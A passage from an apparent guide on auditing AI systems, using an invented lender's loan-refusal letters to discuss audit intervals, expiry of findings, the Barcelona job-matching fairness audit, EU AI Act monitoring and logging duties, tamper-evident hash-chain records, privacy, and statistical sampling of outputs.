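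Quarterly audits of this one unit would take more than the auditor's whole year of 80 planned days and 20 in reserve. Half-yearly audits would leave 16 days for everything else. These figures omit the hours that loan officers and engineers spend finding records and answering questions. Gomez and colleagues treat this burden as a separate limit, because it takes staff away from safety work. They would use quarterly or half-yearly audits only for the fastest-changing units and after a serious failure, when someone has to confirm over several rounds that the repair still works.

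Unscheduled reviews take less work because they are narrow. The rapid assurance review that Gomez and colleagues cite takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. The lender's reserve would cover two 10-day reviews a year. Unscheduled reviews tend to come when the staff involved are already busy with the incident that prompted the review.

The right interval also depends on what is being audited, because findings about models go out of date faster than findings about governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out a three-speed scheme for outside auditors of the most advanced AI companies. Slow-moving elements such as governance, safety culture and incident response get a deep assessment once or twice a year. A release, a training run or an incident prompts a separate review. For the fastest-changing elements, such as configuration,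 drift and users' behaviour, software continuously logs changes and raises an alert when the system departs from the approved settings.

The lender would therefore audit decision rights and the complaints procedure every year, review the letters whenever either model changes, and check the live settings every night. Brundage and colleagues add that how quickly something changes is not the only consideration. The cut-off seldom changes, but a single unauthorised change would affect every later application, so the nightly check should include it too.

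### When a conclusion expires

Readers can tell when an audit finding no longer applies if it states what it covers and when it lapses. Instead of writing that "the refusal letters are accurate", which has no obvious end date, the lender's auditor could write that from January to March, version 4 of the language model and version 7 of the scoring model produced letters that met the 99 per cent criterion for salaried applicants. The auditor could add that the finding lapses after a year at the latest.

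A new version of either model triggers an extra audit. So does a new group of applicants, such as self-employed people, whose incomes vary from month to month. The third trigger is an incident that may show the earlier finding was wrong from the start, such as several applicants proving that their letters gave false reasons. The fourth is crossing a threshold that the lender fixed in advance, such as a refusal rate above 30 per cent or a doubling of the rate at which officers correct drafts. Someone has to investigate a crossed threshold, even though the cause may be innocent.

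Brundage and colleagues would build these conditions into the certificate. A "live" certificate lists the assumptions it rests on, and a material change automatically flags or downgrades it until an auditor has reviewed the change. Companies would warn auditors of upcoming changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI systems may change far more often than aircraft makers do, and sometimes so gradually that nobody can say when the change happened. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new certificate.

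One detailed answer appeared in November 2026. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, an independent researcher's proposal for evaluating AI systems, attaches to each piece of evidence the configuration that produced it, a date for review, sometimes a fixed expiry date, and a list of the components on which it depends. The evaluator labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the label and the size of the change together determine what happens to the evidence:

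| Size of the change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, but it cannot support extending the system's powers. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved. Permission to operate cannot outlast the fixed expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

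The advantage is that one change does not invalidate every finding. At the lender, a major new language model would invalidate the finding about the letters, which depends critically on the model, but would not affect the finding about who can move the cut-off, which does not depend on it at all. In Srivastava's example, an invented customer-service agent that can pay refunds, a major model change invalidates one of four pieces of evidence, requires retesting of another and review of a third, and does not affect the fourth.

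The entries in the table and the proposal's other thresholds and intervals are illustrative defaults, and Srivastava says that each organisation must set and justify its own. Srivastava also says that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. Users of the method must judge for themselves how large a change is, and a provider may call an update minor even when it alters half the lender's letters. Small changes can also add up. If the lender's staff patch a merely relevant component every week, the table still requires no action after the fiftieth patch, even if the component now works quite differently. Srivastava recommends a limit on accumulated changes but does not specify one.

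All of these triggers depend on someone noticing the event. The lender could ask the provider for advance notice of new versions. It could also send the same set of old cases to the language model every week and compare the letters with earlier ones, which would help it detect changes the provider failed to announce.

### Five years at a public employment agency

The results of a real system can shift substantially without any announced change. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The service searches for candidates with TalentClue, an outside company's platform.

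The audit followed the process through seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst, who translates the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then runs a search on TalentClue, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst makes a shortlist from these by hand, and the employer interviews people and decides.

The data consisted of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with the city's labour force, using official survey figures, and then compared how often different groups reached a shortlist. The main measure was each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 counted as a warning sign, following US employment guidelines from 1978, although EU and Spanish law set no such number. Galdón-Clavell repeated the comparison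 within salary bands, sectors, age groups and types of contract, and tested whether chance could explain the differences.

The overall picture looked fair. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Shortlisting rates within particular kinds of job looked different:

| Candidates | Shortlisted | Comparison group | Ratio |
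|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | Men, 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women, jobs at €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | Men, 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | Men, 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women, part-time jobs | 12.12% | Men, 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | Men, 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Non-binary candidates | 3.51% | Men, 11.89% | 0.30 |
| Candidates from other EU countries | 5.80% | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | 0.57 |

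The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, 13.3 per cent of men and 10.4 per cent of women reached a shortlist. People over 55 were missing altogether, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the data. Galdón-Clavell treats the last two rows of the table as indications only, because there were 285 entries for non-binary candidates and 14.5 per cent of all records gave no country of origin.

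The audit could not establish what caused these differences. The data contained nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24 per cent of records did not include gender. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people. The agency had kept no record of which keywords the analysts used, whether they used the available filters for sex and age, or which candidates the search left out, so no later audit can recover this information.

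The result most relevant to the timing of audits is that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to about 9 per cent, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy.

The falling overall rate explains part of the narrowing. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have halved too, to about 3.25 points. The rest reflects a real change in the groups' relative chances. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and men had the higher rate throughout, the rates would have been roughly 21 and 15 per cent in 2017, a ratio of 0.69, and 9.7 and 8.4 per cent in 2022, a ratio of 0.87. An auditor who applied the 0.80 benchmark only once would have raised a warning in 2017 but not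 in 2022.

This is good evidence that a fairness finding can go out of date while the software appears unchanged, though neither the agency nor the auditors could see whether TalentClue's owner had altered the platform. The study cannot show that repeated audits reduce unfairness, because it looked back once over old records, and there was no audit report in 2018 or 2019 that could have prompted a repair. Galdón-Clavell uses the result to argue for continuous evaluation of systems in use. The result makes a strong case for repeating an audit but a weaker one for auditing continuously, because the gap closed by about one point a year on average and yearly measurements were enough to reveal it.

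### Objections to continuous auditing

The most obvious objection is cost, since the software needs a large initial investment and regular maintenance. Gomez and colleagues note that internal audit teams often lack the digital skills it requires. It also collects large volumes of sensitive data that need protection. They recommend using it selectively, on logs, access rights and other controls where a fault can appear overnight. Srivastava adds that an organisation that cannot fund every check should pay for the most consequential ones first, reserve some capacity for random audits, and report what it could not fund instead of quietly giving those items a lower priority.

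Repeated interviews and requests for documents cause audit fatigue, and staff may begin to answer mechanically. Continuous auditing can relieve them because the software collects logs without asking anyone, but it can also replace the requests with alerts. If the lender's nightly check flags 200 letters and an officer has time to read 20, the other 180 are effectively unchecked. In Srivastava's scheme, an overloaded reviewer is a reason to refer the matter to a higher authority.

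A third objection is that auditing software can also be wrong, so it needs its own audit, and so does whatever performs that audit. Gomez and colleagues mention this "infinite regress" without resolving it. A practical reply is to test the auditing software with deliberately planted faults, which is one form of what Srivastava calls scheduled challenge. Each quarter, the lender's auditor could put 20 letters with known wrong reasons into a test copy of the system and count how many the software finds. A person can verify 20 letters by reading them, so no further layer of software is necessary. This limits the regress for known kinds of fault but doesn't help with kinds nobody thought to plant, which is one reason to keep the slower audits in which a person looks at the whole process afresh.

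### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

European law requires continuous monitoring of some AI systems, mainly by the companies that supply them. Under Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

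The article requires monitoring but does not set fixed intervals for audits. A provider that collects complaints but never analyses them would not meet this duty, even if its files were complete.

Monitoring is difficult because others hold much of the necessary data. Under the article, deployers may supply data, and Galdón-Clavell points out that in hiring, the deployer's own work generates most of the data that matters, including applications, filtering and shortlists. In Barcelona, the platform's owner knew how the matching worked and the agency had the records of who reached a shortlist, so neither could have evaluated the whole process alone. If the lender had bought its scoring model from a vendor, the vendor would have the monitoring duty, but the lender would have the records of refusals and repayments. Their contract would need to specify which of these records the lender passes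 on, how often, and how soon the vendor must report a fault or a new version.

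## What the system must record about each output

An auditor who examines a refusal months later can use only what the lender saved at the time. Most software automatically records what it does in files called logs. A typical line in the lender's log might be "letter sent, 11:05". An engineer can see from this line that the service was running, but it doesn't help anyone establish why the applicant received that letter.

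### One record for one refused loan

The table below shows a complete record for an invented applicant who asked for €15,000 in March and received a letter that gave a short employment history as the reason for the decision. A tool call is a request the system sends to another program. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. A random seed is the starting number software uses to generate its random choices.

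| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and times | Application 31847; scored on 12 March at 10:42:07, letter drafted at 10:42:15 | Which rules and versions were in force, and what happened first |
| Input as received | Income €2,400 a month; 14 months in current job; debts €11,200; two missed payments; bureau file of 11 March | Whether the system used wrong or outdated facts |
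| Scoring model and result | Version 7; score 0.78; cut-off 0.82; debts lowered the score most | Whether the refusal followed the lender's rule, and whether the letter names the right factor |
| Tool calls | Credit bureau answered; policy search for "time in current job" returned one passage | Whether a failed or badly worded request left information out |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, edition 12, section 6.1 on length of employment | Which policy wording the language model received |
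| Language model and instructions | Provider's version 4; standing instructions, revision 31 | Whether a new model or new instructions caused the fault |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; at most 300 words | Whether a setting explains an odd or incomplete letter |
| Random seed | None: the provider does not offer one | Whether a different letter on a second run is due to chance or to a changed system |
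| Output | Full text of the draft, with short employment as the reason | What the system wrote, as opposed to what an officer added |
| Human action | Officer 118 opened the draft at 11:05:10 and sent it unchanged at 11:05:16, without opening the score record | Whether a person checked the letter |
| Approval | No. 57, 2 February, head of consumer lending; for these versions and salaried applicants only | Whether anyone had authorised this version for this kind of applicant |

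With this record, the auditor can partly trace how the wrong reason arose. Debts lowered the score most, but the policy search covered only employment, so the language model received no passage about debts. The officer then approved the draft in six seconds. If the lender had not kept the search and its result, the auditor might have blamed the language model alone. The record still doesn't prove that the search caused the error, because the language model also received the score record and could have used it. To test this, someone would have to rerun the case with the missing passage included.

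The lender can store each edition of the policy once and put only the edition number in each record, provided that nobody overwrites the old editions. It should also write "none" where there was nothing to record, as with the seed, because an auditor cannot tell whether an empty field means nothing happened or the logging failed.

In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) warn against collecting everything a system can log, and choose what to record based on the questions an auditor will ask. One of their projects concerned a federal agency that used machine learning to extract key details from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded, which required a completion status for each run, and how the model's average confidence changed over time, which required dated confidence values. The weakness of this approach is that an unforeseen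 question may need a field that nobody kept, such as the analysts' search keywords at the employment agency in Barcelona.

### Approvals beside technical events

The approval in the last row comes from a manager, and organisations often keep such decisions apart from their technical logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompt templates, settings and approvals were in force that day. They have to piece this together from experiment trackers, engineering logs, configuration files and email threads.

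The proposed remedy is a single chronological audit trail. Engineers add small pieces of code, called emitters, to the existing software. An emitter writes an entry whenever a training run ends, a new version goes into service, a setting changes or a request arrives. Managers and compliance staff can use a separate tool to record approvals, waivers (limited exceptions from normal controls) and attestations (formal statements, for example that a licence covers the training data) in the same trail. Each of these entries lists the person responsible, the reason, the versions concerned and any conditions.

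The store is append-only, so people and programs can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment (one installation of the system in live use) concerned, the details, and two codes that reveal tampering.

Because the fields are uniform, an auditor can filter the trail by model or deployment and read the result as a timeline. At the lender, it might look like this:

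- 2 February: the head of consumer lending approves language model version 4 for salaried applicants.
- 3 February: version 4 goes into service.
- 9 March: an engineer changes how the policy search words its queries.
- 12 March: the system drafts the letter to applicant 31847.

The auditor can see at once that no approval accompanies the change of 9 March, because approvals and technical changes are in the same list. An organisation can also require such approvals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest extra requirements for particular sectors, such as approval before any high-risk system goes into service.

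The trail can extend across companies even if they will not share their logs. The language model's provider could publish a signed reference to one of its log entries, with a version number and a code computed from the model file. The lender's auditor could then check which version was in use without seeing the provider's confidential data.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the trail works with common development tools. They have not tested it in a working organisation, and they leave open whether such a trail changes how people behave. For each request, the library records the time taken, codes computed from the request and the response, and optionally a short preview. The record would show that the system drafted a letter on 12 March, but not the applicant's income or the text of the letter. The lender would have to keep those in a separate log that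 fewer people can access.

### A record built around the decision

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a fixed format for recording individual decisions. Its six groups of fields cover the inputs and their versions, the rules or model applied, the other systems involved, the quality of the evidence, any human override, and the time.

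| | Ojewale and colleagues | Solozobov |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | An event in the system's life, such as a deployment or a request | One decision |
| Inputs | A code computed from the request, with a link to a fuller log | A list of inputs with their sources and versions |
| Approval of the version | A separate entry with the person, reason and conditions | No dedicated field |
| Human action | A link from the output to the later decision, in no fixed format | Whether someone overrode the result and, if so, who, when and why |
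| Evidence that it works | A working library, but no trial in an organisation | A published format, with size and speed estimated from other systems |

Both formats include a deployment identifier, so the lender could keep a decision record for each application and use the identifier to find the approvals and changes in the wider trail.

Solozobov allows records of three sizes: the smallest takes 200 to 500 bytes, the middle one 2 to 5 kilobytes and the full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. Every record must contain ten fields: the version of the format, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic used, the result, whether a human overrode it, the time, a sequence number, the codes against tampering and the size of the record. These do not include the inputs or the model's version. The smallest record of the refusal would show that a model refused application 31847 on 12 March and that nobody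 overrode it, which is too little to answer most of the lender's questions. Solozobov therefore recommends at least the middle size for high-risk systems, and the full record when a human overrides the result or an alert goes off.

The rules on human action would also require too little information when an officer at the lender approves a draft unchanged. If an officer changes a decision, the record must contain the original result, the new one, the officer's pseudonym and the reason. But if the officer sends the draft unchanged after six seconds, the record need only note that no override occurred. The lender could log the approval as a separate human decision, for which the format always requires a person and a reason.

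When a machine-learning model makes a decision, the record includes the input and output but not how the model got from one to the other. Ojewale and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

Both formats protect their entries with a hash chain. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that can show whether a model file has changed. In a chain, the program computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new record together:

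h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it.

In a simplified example, four entries record how many seconds officers spent on four drafts. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash and the number of seconds. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 15 instead. It records 78 seconds, and 7 × 15 + 78 = 183, so its hash is 83. Later, someone changes the 6 seconds in entry 2 to 60.

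| Entry | Seconds originally recorded | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 6 | 87 | 41 |
| 3 | 31 | 40 | 18 |
| 4 | 44 | 24 | 70 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, 87, with 41, entry 2 looks correct, but entry 3 no longer matches. The forger has to rewrite every later hash to hide one changed number.

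The toy function is too weak for real use because changing 6 seconds to 106 would leave the hash at 87. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function designed to make it practically impossible to find a second record with the same hash. Their checking program recomputes the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

### What an intact chain cannot prove

If the logging code fails for an hour, the letters from that hour have no entries, but the entries before and after still link up correctly. The auditor can find such a gap only by comparing the log with a separate count of the letters. If the mailing system shows 10,000 refusal letters for March and the log contains 9,940, 60 entries are missing.

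Entries that were false from the start also pass the check. Staff may forget to update a label, so that every record names version 4 while version 5 writes the letters. The chain can show that nobody has altered the label since, but the auditor needs other evidence, such as the provider's own signed entry, to confirm that the label was correct when it was recorded.

Someone who controls the whole log can defeat the check. A database administrator could change 6 to 60, replace the later hashes with 41, 18 and 70, and leave no mismatch in the chain. The administrator could also delete the most recent entries, because the shortened chain would still be valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail, but it can reveal entries missing from the end only if the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be.

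The usual defence is to deposit hashes with an outside party, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest using timestamping services. The lender could send its latest hash to such a service every night. In the toy example, the service would hold 24, so a rebuilt chain ending in 70 would not match and the forgery would be exposed. The hash reveals nothing about the applicants. An administrator could still alter the current day's entries before the nightly deposit, so the lender might deposit hashes hourly for its most sensitive records.

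Digital signatures also help if each program signs its entries with a secret key that the administrator does not have. Solozobov describes an older design by Schneier and Kelsey that keeps changing its keys, so an intruder cannot alter earlier entries unnoticed. The intruder can still delete entries or add false ones after breaking in.

### What developers log in practice

Evidence about actual logging is scarce. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All the projects used software tools for fairness, privacy, explanation or security. The researchers found 2,937 relevant logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a random sample of 340:

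| What the statement recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general or debugging messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned parameters | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

They concluded that developers do not log measures of fairness, privacy or explanation, even in projects that use tools to compute them. They also emailed 2,735 contributors and received 22 replies. One respondent said their logging did not support responsible AI at all because "the top-down commitment is missing".

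The study is useful evidence about developers' habits, but it doesn't show how many lenders could trace a refusal. It covers source code, not the logs of systems in service, and many of the logged items concern training. A message without a metric could still contain a version number or an officer's action. The percentages also don't describe the contents of any log, because one line of code may write a million entries and another none.

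Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI into practice in working systems. They report that developers rarely log such information, but their evidence is the study by Foalem and colleagues, so this is not a second independent finding. Another study in the review examined 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments much more readily than tools for checking models after release. The review also found many proposed designs and prototypes but few tests in realistic production settings. The proposals by Ojewale and colleagues and by Solozobov fit that description.

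### Storage cost and privacy

Saving storage is a poor reason for the lender to keep incomplete records. At 20 kilobytes per full record, 40,000 applications a month take up 800 megabytes, or 9.6 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A hash chain could also keep up with the lender's applications, which arrive at about one a minute. Solozobov's most pessimistic estimate is that a hash chain can process 3 to 13 full records a second.

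By contrast, a payment network that makes 10,000 decisions a second would need about 17 terabytes a day for full records, so it would have to reserve them for the riskiest decisions. Ojewale and colleagues add that someone must be able to search millions of records for anomalies, which requires further software.

Privacy is the harder problem for the lender. The full record contains an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and copying these into a log creates another place from which they can leak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. In some circumstances people can also demand that an organisation erase their data, which is difficult to do in a log that nobody can edit.

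Ojewale and colleagues favour metadata, such as times and version numbers, over raw text. Solozobov would replace personal inputs with hashes by default. This lets an auditor check a value that someone supplies. If the applicant produces a payslip for €2,400, the auditor can hash that figure and compare the result with the record. Without the payslip, the auditor cannot recover the figure or run the application through the model again.

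A plain hash of a small number is also poor protection. Monthly incomes from €1 to €10,000, in whole euros, have only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with the log could quickly hash them all and look for a match. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

It is better to keep the personal data outside the chain. The lender encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, stores the encrypted file in a restricted database and puts only a reference and the file's hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key. The chain remains intact, but nobody can read the applicant's data or investigate the refusal any more, so the lender should make sure that the time for complaints has passed before destroying the key.

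The system should keep full records for accepted applicants as well as refused ones, because an auditor needs comparable data on both to tell whether it refuses one group too often. The officers have privacy interests too. If the records show that an officer spends six seconds on each letter, an auditor can see that human checking is failing, but a manager could use the same records to rank staff by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they would log every access to the audit trail.

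### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum contents for the logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so it does not list the fields that a credit-scoring record needs.

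Solozobov describes the required logs as tamper-resistant, but this is an interpretation, since Article 12 does not mention tampering or hash chains. Solozobov also considers the smallest record enough to meet the basic duty of automatic recording, but thinks that identifying risks requires at least the middle size. No regulator has endorsed this reading.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both duties apply to the lender because it built the scoring model it uses. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of their financial services records, so the lender should check whether those rules require a longer period.

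Six months is too short for the lender's purposes. If the auditor examines the letters once a year and the lender deletes every record after six months, half of the year's records are gone before the audit begins. The lender also can't reconstruct a refusal if the applicant complains in the eighth month. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) use a single check for whether the organisation keeps records long enough to comply with the Act and deletes those it no longer needs.

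None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which sets new dates without rewriting Articles 12, 19 or 26:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems with a listed high-risk use, such as credit scoring or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

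The National Law Review notes that the date for credit assessment was previously 2 August 2026. A system already in service on the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender often replaces its models and edits its instructions, so relying on this exemption for long would be unwise.

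A technical standard could supply the missing list of fields. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 for the logging of AI systems. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues cited it as a reference for operational logs and described the European work on harmonised standards as unfinished. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally recognised, and authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. An ISO/IEC standard does not carry that presumption on its own. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly so that the necessary standards would be ready in time, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news report on the political agreement. A lender that writes ISO/IEC 24970 into a supplier's contract should name the exact draft or edition and still list the fields it needs, including the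 retrieved passages and the approval.

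## Testing a sample of outputs

The lender's log for March contains 10,000 refusal letters with their score records. Software can calculate some figures from the whole log, such as the refusal rate for each age group. But a person has to read each letter to judge whether its reasons are true and clear, and reading all 10,000 would take too long. The auditor therefore reads a sample and uses it to estimate the month's error rate.

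Before drawing the sample, the auditor writes down which letters it should represent and what counts as an error. For example, the auditor has to settle whether a letter that mentions both debts and employment counts as naming the factor that lowered the score most. An auditor who decides such cases while reading may become more lenient as errors add up. A computer then picks the letters at random, and the auditor saves the random seed so a second person can repeat the draw.

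### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every letter has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the month's error rate. However, the sample may include very few letters to people in small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 letters went to self-employed applicants, a sample of 300 would contain about six of those letters.

A stratified sample avoids this. The auditor divides the letters into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. US bank examiners have long done the same when comparing lending decisions. The tables used by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, give separate sample sizes for refused applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a control group.

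In a risk-targeted sample, the auditor favours letters that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for which the policy search returned only one passage. This finds more errors per hour of reading, but the sample's error rate is too high to describe the whole month. Suppose the search returned one passage for 1,000 of the March letters, and the auditor reads 400 of these and 400 of the rest:

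| Policy search returned | Letters in March | Letters read | Wrong | Letters that each one represents | Estimated wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Several passages | 9,000 | 400 | 2 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 22 | | 95 |

The auditor found errors in 22 of 800 letters, or 2.75 per cent, which is far above the lender's 1 per cent limit. Weighting the results to represent all the month's letters lowers the estimate to 95 in 10,000, or 0.95 per cent. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 per cent, so the auditor cannot yet say whether the letters meet the criterion. The weighting works only because every letter had a known chance of selection. If the auditor had read only the one-passage letters, they could not have estimated the error rate in the other 9,000.

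*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the social media company Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but even low-risk posts can be selected, and the score is not used to decide whether a post violates policy. The measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that such reports are a poor substitute for sampling.

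Targeting helps only if the risk score is higher for faulty outputs. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared sampling designs on six datasets. With 500 checked cases from credit-default data, neither stratifying nor targeting alone was clearly better than simple random sampling. Combining them was 1.42 times as efficient as simple random sampling, which would have needed about 710 cases for the same precision. On a small breast cancer dataset, targeting alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

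### How many letters to read

The right sample size depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

Suppose the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of letters. The chance that a single letter is free of the fault is 0.99, so the chance that n letters are all free of it is 0.99ⁿ. This has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

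The auditor therefore reads 299 letters, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes each. If none has the fault, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the fault affects no more than about 1 per cent of letters. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of letters read.

Estimating a rate takes more reading. Suppose about 5 per cent of letters contain a mistake of some kind, and the auditor wants to know the figure to within one percentage point. With p for the expected rate, d for the margin and 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the formula is:

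n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Reading that sample takes 19 of the 32 working days planned for this audit. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the sample size. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of letters, and correcting for the month's total of 10,000 reduces the sample to about 1,540. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) applied the same correction when planning a human check of 1,000 of 19,405 records that an AI system had labelled.

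Comparing two groups takes the most data. Suppose the system refuses 25 per cent of one group and 28 per cent of another. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The corresponding constants are 0.84 and 1.96:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400 in each group

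Software can count the refusals, so nobody has to read these applications. But if one of the groups sends in only 400 applications a month, collecting 3,400 from it takes more than eight months. Comparing that group with a much larger one roughly halves the wait. Even a clear difference in refusal rates doesn't prove unfair treatment, since the groups may differ in income or debts.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

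Each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the lender's letters are fine all year and the auditor runs an independent test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. An auditor who repeated an ordinary test after every new letter, and never stopped, would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

A sequential test allows checking after every letter. The version below belongs to a family that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares an acceptable error rate of 1 per cent with an unacceptable one of 3 per cent. The auditor starts a running total at 1 and updates it after each randomly drawn letter:

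- If the letter is wrong, multiply the total by 3, because an error is three times as likely at a 3 per cent rate (0.03 / 0.01).
- If the letter is correct, multiply it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98.
- If the total ever reaches 20, raise the alarm.

| Errors in 300 letters | Running total after 300 letters |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 17 |
| 9 | 52 |

If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99), which is exactly 1. At lower error rates it is below 1. The total therefore does not grow on average while the letters meet the criterion. By Ville's inequality, a running total that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c. With the alarm set at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the test. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026)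 points out that this limit holds no matter when or why the auditor stops checking.

If the error rate is 3 per cent from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 230 to 310 letters on average. An error rate of 1.5 per cent also breaks the lender's rule, but at that rate the total tends to shrink, so the alarm may never come. The absence of an alarm therefore does not prove that the letters meet the criterion. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found a similar problem with a sequential test for differences between groups, such as different approval rates in a credit system. When the true difference was close to the permitted one, the test often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion.

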